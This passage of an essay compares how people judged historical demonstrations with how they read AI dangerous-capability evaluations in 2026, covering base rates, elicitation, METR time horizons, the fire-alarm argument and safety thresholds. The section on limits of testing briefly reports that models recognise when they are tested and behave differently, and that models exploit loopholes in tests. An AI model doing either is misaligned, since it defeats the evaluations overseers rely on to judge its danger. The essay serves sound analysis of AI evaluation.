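Other evidence from 2026 suggests that laboratory work is still hard for AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects up to the point where scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. A beginner, unlike an expert, usually couldn't supply such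 a hint.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar gap among scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The company was concerned that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday results because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

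After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, which is surprisingly close agreement because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, even before allowing for better models. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and they want to see whether laboratory results do the same.

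## What separated good judgments from bad ones

Most people dismissed the Wright brothers' flights, newspapers overrated the perceptron, and vision researchers got AlexNet about right. Anything the better judgments had in common might help people judge new demonstrations. In the table, the delay is the time from the demonstration to the evidence that settled how people should have judged it.

| Demonstration | Who judged it | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Delay |
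|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright flights, 1903–05 | Press, US Army, aviators | Mostly dismissed | Practical airplanes | Over 4½ years |
| Neutrons on uranium, 1934 | Physicists and chemists | Splitting missed, Noddack's suggestion dismissed | Uranium had split | Over 4 years |
| Georgetown translation, 1954 | Press, US agencies | Overrated | Good translation by other methods | Decades |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Press, then AI researchers | Overrated, later dismissed | Larger networks see and translate | Decades |
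| Fission, 1939 | Physicists | Accepted | Confirmed | Under 4 weeks |
| Digit-reading network, 1989 | Banks, vision researchers | Used for checks, doubted for photographs | Larger versions recognize photographs | 23 years |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Physicists and chemists | Rejected after tests | No reliable cell | About 4 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Vision researchers | Accepted | Errors kept falling | About a year |
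| GPT-3, 2020 | AI researchers, forecasters | Divided, mostly underestimated | Rapid progress | About 5 years |
| GPT-4's software exploits, 2024 | Security specialists | Doubted | Later models exploited new flaws | About 2 years |
| Virology test, 2025 | Biosecurity experts | Overrated as a guide to beginners | Little help in the 2025 laboratory trial | About 10 months |
| Ten Erdős problems, 2025 | Mathematicians | Rejected | Claim was false | Almost none |
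| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Security specialists, governments | Divided | Jump confirmed for exploits | 2 months |
| Riemann proof, 2026 | Mathematicians | Accepted | Computer checks confirmed the proof | 1 day |

People mostly judged correctly whether a claimed result was real, and the main exceptions are the Wright flights and the uranium experiments of 1934. They were much worse at judging what a clearly real result would lead to. The two programs of the 1950s ran as described, and OpenAI's o3 did outscore virologists, but people couldn't tell from these results how soon computers would translate ordinary text or whether a chatbot could coach a beginner. AlexNet is the only demonstration in the table whose promise most specialists quickly judged correctly.

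### Cheap replication

Outsiders judged fission in 1939, cold fusion, AlexNet and the Riemann proof quickly and correctly, as one would expect when they can easily repeat a result. The clearest counterexample is the uranium work of 1934, which several laboratories repeated successfully while agreeing on the wrong explanation. Replication also could not settle the arguments about the Georgetown program, the perceptron, the digit network or GPT-3, because those arguments were about later versions of those systems.

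Replication was not always necessary. Nobody could copy the Wrights' airplane in 1905, but Henry Weaver reached the right answer by spending a day with people who had watched it fly. The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar for Mythos by testing the model itself. A broader explanation therefore works better: people judged well when someone other than the demonstrator could easily check whether the claim was true, and did. This also fits the 1934 case, where the experiment that would have revealed fission was feasible but nobody tried it.

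Failed replications are harder to interpret. Bacteriologists believed for decades that bacteria reproduce only by dividing. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum found that some bacteria also recombine their genes, a form of sex. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, note that the techniques of the time revealed this in only 5% of strains of the species Lederberg and Tatum used. If ten laboratories had each tried one strain at random, there would have been a 60% chance that all of them found nothing (0.95^10). The failures to reproduce cold fusion are better evidence, because laboratories were copying a cell that had supposedly worked.

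### Whether theory allowed it

Physicists had theoretical objections to both fission and cold fusion, and were wrong about fission but apparently right about cold fusion. The case against fission was weaker because it relied on an untested assumption about how a nucleus splits, while the case against cold fusion included a prediction about radiation that people tested.

Theory was little help in judging most of the other demonstrations. No accepted theory ruled out machine translation, larger neural networks or AI that finds software flaws, and people misjudged each of them at some point. Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons were correct, but they covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights.

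In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery *premature* if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what a field already accepts. His main example was a 1944 report by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA from dangerous pneumonia bacteria could make harmless ones dangerous. This suggested that genes are made of DNA, but most biologists thought DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, so they couldn't see how it could carry information.

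According to Stent, geneticists knew about Avery's result but couldn't do much with it. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species, which meant DNA was more varied than people had thought. Two years later Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists then quickly accepted that genes are DNA.

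Stent did not think scientists should have behaved differently. He applied the idea to claims of his own day, such as reports that injecting an animal with tissue extracts from a trained animal could give it a memory. He saw no point in brain researchers checking these reports, because even a true result would not have connected with anything they knew. Hook similarly argues in *Scientific Dissent* that the initial skepticism about Noddack's uranium suggestion was defensible, even though she was right. Both writers cite the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed at first and accepted only decades later. Polanyi thought the rejection had been unavoidable, because a field that took every odd result seriously would be overwhelmed by false ones.

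Several people who had been there disputed Stent's history. The geneticist Bentley Glass (1974) recalled in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* that participants at a 1946 meeting discussed Avery's work widely and with great interest. They held back because a trace of protein might remain in the DNA and nobody yet knew whether the effect extended to other traits and species. Lederberg (1972) writes in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* that people at the same meeting kept asking whether his own discovery was just another example of Avery's.

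Chargaff's work is harder for Stent to explain. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* reports that Chargaff switched his laboratory to nucleic acids after reading Avery's paper. The work that supposedly connected Avery's discovery to accepted knowledge was therefore a response to it, so at least one scientist could do a great deal with the discovery. Glass still accepts Stent's criterion for three cases where recognition took longer, including Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which were neglected for 35 years. He also proposes lack of generality as a separate cause of neglect.

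Stent's criterion can explain why scientists rejected a claim, but it also can't be used to judge whether a new claim is true. Noddack's suggestion and cold fusion were both premature in his sense, and only Noddack's was right. Ignoring premature claims is sensible when most are false and checking them is expensive. It served physicists badly in 1934, when they already had the equipment to look for fission.

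Whether a claim connects to accepted knowledge also depends on how hard people try to connect it. Meitner and Frisch connected fission to accepted physics over a Christmas holiday, and Bohr agreed within five minutes. Zuckerman and Lederberg's term *postmature*, for a discovery that scientists could have made and understood earlier, may describe fission better than "premature" does. They add that people can recognize premature and postmature discoveries only in retrospect. Stent disagreed, but he was answering a different question, which was whether scientists can tell today that a claim doesn't fit what they know. They can, although they can't yet tell that it is a discovery. Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* collects responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers, and the historian Stephen Brush writes that they did not reach agreement.

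### A series of improving results

Dismissals often start from the observation that a new device works badly. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is true of almost every first version. He gives five examples:

- The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship.
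- The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks.
- The first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland.
- The equipment that first purified penicillin made too little of it, and the first person treated died.
- The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

His explanation is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. Builders had to trade other useful features for range to get a First World War bomber across an ocean. Progress then often speeds up, because the first version leaves many easy improvements. The intensity of the strongest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser appeared in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Computer hardware is a counterexample,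 since it improved at a steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

Korzekwa also writes that smaller, less famous advances usually come shortly before a major one, and that experts disagree about which methods will work until someone succeeds. Few researchers in the race to build a laser expected the winning design to work. If this is typical, disagreement among experts is poor evidence that a breakthrough is far away.

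The clearest exception he knows of is the first nuclear weapon, which was devastating immediately. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and their materials were extremely scarce, so they solved many practical problems before testing a device. How exceptional this was depends on what counts as the first version, because Frisch's experiment in 1939 and Fermi's reactor in 1942 had already demonstrated the underlying physics, though neither could be used as a weapon.

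Korzekwa's examples come mostly from a project on sudden jumps in technology, which relied on suggestions from the public and favored technologies with clear measures of progress. He acknowledges this bias and puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. Someone who studied guns or computers, which have no obvious first version, might see different patterns. The choice of measure also matters, since the first transatlantic cable was a terrible telegraph but delivered a message much faster than a ship could.

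His examples are all successes, which is the bigger limitation for judging demonstrations. Failed technologies presumably had terrible first versions too. If so, important and unimportant technologies are about equally likely to perform poorly at first, so a poor first performance should barely change anyone's estimate of a technology's importance. Improvement over time could be more informative if failed technologies improve less.

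The cases mostly support this. The Wrights flew much farther each year, AlexNet's successors made fewer errors each year, and Anthropic's models went from 2 working exploits to 181 on the same Firefox test. Cold fusion researchers, on the other hand, never arrived at a cell that worked reliably, and Georgetown's researchers soon abandoned their coding. But there are three counterexamples:

- **Fission in 1939.** Physicists had a new effect and no trend, and they were right to take it seriously.
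- **The digit network.** Early attempts to extend it to larger and more complicated images went badly, so anyone who had extrapolated from them would have given up on a method that eventually worked.
- **The virology test.** AI models' scores on biology questions had been rising, but beginners who used the models did little better in the laboratory.

The last counterexample suggests a refinement, which is that a trend is useful only if someone has measured the ability people care about.

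### Tasks narrowed to fit the method

People overrated the Georgetown and perceptron demonstrations, which used sentences and squares that suited the programs processing them. The virology test had a less obvious version of this fault, because experts had written its questions. By contrast, ImageNet's photographs and the Riemann hypothesis came from people who did not build the systems that later succeeded on them.

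Testing a method on a narrow task gives weaker evidence of broad ability, but it doesn't show that the method is limited to such tasks. The digit network read single digits that other software had already separated, and GPT-4 received descriptions of the flaws it exploited. Much broader abilities followed in both cases.

This explanation also doesn't account for several of the worst misjudgments. People misjudged the Wrights' flights and the uranium experiments even though nobody had simplified them in a misleading way.

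### Trust, secrecy and something to sell

In 1961, the sociologist Bernard Barber wrote an influential paper on how scientists themselves resist discoveries. According to its subtitle, quoted in *resistance to scientific discovery* (Lederberg, 2004), this resistance had been studied less than the religious and ideological kinds. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) summarizes the causes in his examples as conflict with the science in vogue, professional specialization and the discoverer's standing among scientists.

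These reasons for resistance all appear in the cases. Noddack's suggestion contradicted the physics of the time. Meitner told Strassmann, a chemist, to leave such matters to physicists. The Wrights were unknown bicycle makers. But Fleischmann and Pons were also chemists contradicting accepted nuclear physics, and their critics were apparently right. Since Barber collected examples of resisted discoveries, his paper can't show how often resistance for these reasons is a mistake.

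Reputation was not a reliable guide either. Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for elements he had not made, and Fleischmann was a respected electrochemist. Hook adds the example of Linus Pauling, one of the leading chemists of the twentieth century, who proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA that contained elementary mistakes.

Secrecy and commercial motives are no better guides to whether a claim is true. The Wrights were secretive and wanted to sell their machine, but they were telling the truth. OpenAI had the same interest in good publicity when its staff made the false claim about Erdős problems as when it announced the real result on unit distances seven months later. Anthropic was selling AI models and withholding most of its evidence when it announced Mythos, but independent tests supported its claim about exploits. Hook criticizes Fleischmann for announcing cold fusion at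 a press conference without enough detail. The lack of detail was a good reason to withhold belief, mainly because it made the claim harder to check.

### Obstacles that money and effort could remove

A real capability can remain impractical for decades if nobody knows how to improve it. Missing knowledge about language held back machine translation after 1954, and money and effort could not supply it. Money and effort have not turned cold fusion into a working power source either. Other early demonstrations needed things that money and effort could supply. The Wrights needed practice and moderate changes to their machine, fission needed an enormous wartime project, and the successors of AlexNet and GPT-3 needed more computing power and data. Money and effort later supplied what AI needed in mathematics and software security as well.

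The digit network is a partial counterexample. It was held back by a lack of computing power, which no budget in 1990 could have fixed, but chips made for video games later did. The perceptron faced both kinds of obstacle, since hardware was slow and there was no good way to train several layers. It is still unclear which kind beginners face in the biology laboratory.

Obstacles are easy to call removable once someone has removed them, so predictions made beforehand are a fairer test. Krizhevsky's team, which had compared networks of different sizes, correctly predicted in 2012 that faster chips and more data would improve its results. Yngve, after years of disappointing translations, correctly told ALPAC that fully automatic translation required basic knowledge nobody had. Dostert had tried only one size of system when he wrongly expected about 100 rules to be enough for a much larger vocabulary.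 Minsky and Papert had proofs about a simpler kind of network, and they wrongly judged that adding layers to the perceptron would be sterile. Four forecasts are very few, but they suggest that people can identify the kind of obstacle in advance if they have seen how performance responds to more resources.

### How much fourteen cases can establish

With so few cases and six explanations, some agreement will occur by luck. A worthless explanation with an even chance of fitting each case would still fit at least 10 of the 14 about 9% of the time. If all six were worthless and independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one did that well. The actual comparison is weaker than this calculation implies, because anyone deciding whether an explanation fits already knows how each case ended. Six of the cases also involve recent language models, so they are not really separate evidence.

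The cases are also a biased sample. The capability eventually arrived in 11 of the 14, whereas only about one in twenty highly promising medical findings led to a licensed treatment. Three disappointments are far too few to show how failures differ from successes. A proper test would rate a large, unselected set of new demonstrations on all six points and then see what became of them.

The evidence is limited, but it suggests that people best judged whether a result was real when they had an independent check and used it. Repeated measurements of the relevant ability were the best guide to what a result would lead to. Fission is the main exception, but physicists in 1939 could calculate the energy released and had physical reasons to expect spare neutrons, which was a good substitute for a measured trend. The demonstrator's reputation and motives were the least useful guide, although people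 discussed them in nearly every case.

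## Reading a capability evaluation as a warning

Companies run dangerous-capability evaluations because they can't wait years to find out what a new AI model can do. The meaning of a result depends on the test's miss rate, its false-alarm rate, and the base rate of dangerous models.

### What a result does to the odds

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, in the sense that they would greatly help someone who wanted to cause serious harm. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would look like this:

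| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 190 | 230 | 17% |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 760 | 770 | 1.3% |

A positive result raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 17%, so most flagged models are safe. A negative result lowers it to about 1.3%. The odds of danger start at 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 0.80/0.20, or 4, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.80, or ¼.

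Suppose weak elicitation cuts the detection rate from 80% to 40%. The test then misses 30 of the 50 dangerous models, and a model that tests negative still has about a 3.8% chance of being dangerous, not much below the original 5%. Weak elicitation would probably reduce false alarms too, but even if the false-alarm rate fell to 10%, that chance would drop only to 3.4%.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. A model flagged by two such tests, each with the original rates, would have a 46% chance of being dangerous. Two written tests may share a fault, which is a reason to follow a cheap written test with a different kind of test, such as a laboratory trial.

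All these rates are invented. To measure real ones, testers would need a large set of models they already knew to be dangerous or safe, and nobody has one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A 17% chance of danger can justify one precaution and not another. A simple rule is to take a precaution if

cost < p × L × s

where p is the probability of danger, L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and s is the share of that loss the precaution would avert. If the loss would be $10 billion and the precaution would avert half of it, the most it is worth paying is:

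| Evidence about the model | Chance of danger | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17% | $870 million |
| No test | 5% | $250 million |
| Passed a test with weak elicitation | 3.8% | $190 million |
| Passed a test with good elicitation | 1.3% | $65 million |

A delay that costs $100 million is therefore worthwhile after the weak test but not after the good one, even though the model passed both tests. The cost should include what users lose, such as the answers a medical researcher doesn't get because the safeguards block the questions.

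Szilard reasoned this way in 1939 when he wanted precautions against a chain reaction that Fermi reportedly considered only 10% likely. But the rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss can justify any precaution, however small the probability. The share of the loss that a precaution would avert is also often a guess, and it can be negative if, for example, a delay lets a less careful developer get ahead. The rule is most useful for easy precautions against large losses, where even a rough probability is enough to decide. If a precaution would be burdensome and there is time, it often makes sense to run a better test first.

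### Why a low score reassures only briefly

A low score can become outdated because new models are better, or because someone finds a better way to use the old ones. Both happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but when the benchmark came out in March, leading AI models scored under 1%.

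In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why its model GPT-5.6 had done so badly at the benchmark's simple games. The results had puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that condensed long records so that the model could continue. GPT-5.6 then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public scoreboard had got past the first.

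Newer models then did much better on both kinds of setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later ones.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

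The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also affected the score. At medium effort on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6%. Someone who tested it only that way would have seen it fail most of the benchmark, even though it could complete nearly all of it.

The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, so ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has good reason to keep it. But the adapted score is more relevant when testing for danger, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best.

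ARC-AGI-3 may exaggerate how quickly low scores usually become outdated. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models fail, and the benchmarks that models master within months get the most attention. ARC-AGI-3 also measures skill at puzzles rather than a dangerous capability.

The research group METR has a more regular measure of progress. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will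 grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months:

| Months after a test | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 10 times |

Suppose a harmful software project requires a model that can handle 40-hour tasks, and the best model tested can handle 10-hour ones. That gap is only two doublings of task length, or about seven months. The calculation doesn't apply to laboratory biology, where nobody has measured a comparable trend.

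A test can also become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison rough. Even someone who knew the test well had trouble telling how fast models were improving once they were near its ceiling.

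### Why a high score may mislead

The virology test of 2025 showed that a model can outscore experts and still be poor at coaching beginners. METR's November results suggest that this problem is broader. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks like these, but a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

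Data from inside AI companies support this caution. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents needed no help to complete 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with projections based on METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees.

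Naam's title is too strong. Those ratios test other people's extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and companies may estimate task lengths differently from METR. For example, an engineer who knows the company's code well could finish in two hours what would take an outsider a day. But a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in estimation alone. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and a definite right answer, which much real work lacks.

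How easily success can be checked may help people judge which dangerous-capability scores to take most seriously. An attacker can quickly check whether a software exploit works, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. Exploit tests were therefore a fairly good guide to what models could do to real software. In a biology laboratory, it may take days to learn that an experiment has failed, and the cause may still be unclear. Scores on written biology tests were misleading about what models could do there. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but these results agree with METR's finding that models are weaker where success is hard to check.

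Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list further limits of testing in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. Most of these limits would make a test miss danger:

- Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.
- Tests don't cover new uses that nobody has thought of yet.
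- *Red teams*, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often have too little time or access. Their results also depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model has.

Other limits can cause errors in either direction. Models sometimes exploit loopholes in a test, so they can score high without having the ability it was meant to measure. Benchmarks also vary greatly in quality.

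The first limit is especially serious because it may affect very capable models most. A weak model probably can't tell a test from real use or act on the difference, but a very capable one might. A test could therefore have an 80% detection rate for ordinary models and a much lower one for the models that people most need to catch. Bengio and colleagues rightly warn that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low. But as the worked example shows, a negative result from a good test is real evidence of safety, though it is hard to know whether the test was good.

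### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no unmistakable event will settle these arguments before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, though some people hope for one. AGI means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can.

His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. They responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, all three would have done nothing in only about 2% of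 groups (0.25³).

The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

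He expects many signs of progress in AI but none that people will generally accept as a warning, because they can always explain an achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. The first impressive task a machine masters is likely to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. Each new result can therefore mean that AI has advanced or that the task was easy.

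Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to raise the alarm either. He writes that leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it or when their own work stops feeling difficult. He argues that neither will happen until very late, and that people outside the leading project will know even less. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers in which those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years. He takes this gap as a sign that the researchers did not base their estimates on any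 real model of progress.

He concludes that people who plan to start working on safety once the signs are clear will start too late or never.

### Replies to the argument

Yudkowsky's history is selective. He relies on Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away and on Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction, and both technologies arrived soon afterward. Other people made the opposite mistake, such as Dostert, who thought machine translation was close when it wasn't. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a forecast of fifty years is sometimes right. But he describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, and doesn't mention that Fermi was preparing an experiment to find out.

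Researchers can also be surprised without having reasoned badly. If you roll a 20-sided die until it lands on 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs arrive somewhat like this, a researcher could predict that one is decades away, see it happen a year later, and still have judged the evidence correctly. This reply defends the forecasters but supports Yudkowsky's main point, since the earlier rolls give no sign that a 1 is coming. The analogy fits AI less well now than in 2017, because researchers now have trends to measure.

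The gap in the survey's answers may also have a more ordinary explanation. The researchers who answered 121 years had first estimated dates for several particular occupations, which may have led them to put "all occupations" later than any of those. The gap is still too big to inspire confidence in the answers.

The most useful reply is that people leave the building when a fire alarm sounds partly because schools and employers have made them practice. An institution could likewise pick a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance, announce what it will do when the sign appears, and rehearse. The sign wouldn't need to be a natural event that convinces everybody.

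### The argument and the events of 2026

Yudkowsky made two claims that the events of 2026 can test, at least partly. The first is that people will keep disagreeing about what each sign means, and they did. On the day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but said that the result was not proof of AGI and that the key question was how robust the ability was. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), rejected the whole year's evidence, arguing that recent hacking incidents mainly revealed poor security and that the mathematical results were less original than they looked. Their argument about the mathematical results is hard to maintain after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months later.

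Opinion divided even more sharply in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas the most aggressive forecaster among them had previously given even odds of this before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that "we are running out of time." Less than two weeks later, Naam published his criticism of such forecasts.

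The second claim, that people will be too afraid of embarrassment to act without an agreed sign, held up less well. Governments responded to Claude Mythos within weeks, while security specialists were still arguing about whether it was a real jump in capability. Officials may be more like the student alone in the room than the students in groups, because responding is their job and doing nothing could embarrass them more than acting.

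But Yudkowsky was writing about AGI, and Mythos posed a narrower danger with familiar remedies, such as fixing software. The response to Mythos counts against the broad idea that officials never act on disputed evidence about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a disputed claim that AI might soon surpass people at everything.

### Thresholds set in advance

AI companies have tried to build something like a fire alarm for dangerous capabilities. In a *frontier AI safety framework*, a company describes capabilities that would make a model more dangerous and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated these frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Most are voluntary, though a few governments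 have begun to turn parts of them into law.

Several companies had to apply the idea that year. Their tests could not rule out that new models would give beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so the companies in effect treated the uncertain results as positive and released the models with additional safeguards.

This rule makes sense because it gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. Under a rule that required proof of danger, a company would benefit from weak elicitation, because a careless test would find nothing and the company could release its model without safeguards. A careless test doesn't help a company that has to rule danger out. The rule also makes sense because a filter that blocks some biology questions is a small burden compared with an epidemic, so it can be worthwhile even if the chance of danger is only a few percent.

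The Active Site trial later found that models from 2025 gave beginners little help in the laboratory. The companies' decision to use safeguards still looks reasonable on the evidence they had, because they made it before that result was available. The trial was also too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate, so it doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

The case against the rule is that nobody can completely rule out danger. Even the good test in the worked example leaves a 1.3% chance of it. A company that acts whenever some chance remains will act every time, whatever the test result. The rule therefore needs to define "rule out" with a number, or at least describe what evidence would be enough. The rule also becomes harder to defend as precautions become more burdensome. Withholding a model entirely because of an unresolved doubt could deprive many people of something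 useful.

Setting thresholds in advance has advantages whichever way the burden of proof falls. A company can choose them before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it has less reason to fool itself. It can prepare safeguards early, and outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. But people have to choose a threshold before they understand the danger, and they may measure the wrong ability, as the virology test did for beginners. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world, and no established way to check a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable before release. They say governments may lock in useless rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

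A company that sets a threshold can also revise it, and sometimes it should, because better evidence may show that the original was badly placed. But outsiders can find it hard to distinguish a justified correction from a change made because the limit had become inconvenient. Publishing the reasons for the change, along with the test results under the old and new thresholds, would make this easier.

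Even when a threshold includes a number, people can disagree about whether it has been met, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI doing that research rather than to more computing power or other resources. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

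METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up is exactly at Anthropic's threshold, and its range extends well above and below it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was then making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may therefore depend on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or just most of it. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Still, the threshold has made this disagreement much narrower than the one over AGI, since both sides accept that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and disagree about whether the speed-up is large enough to trigger the company's commitments.
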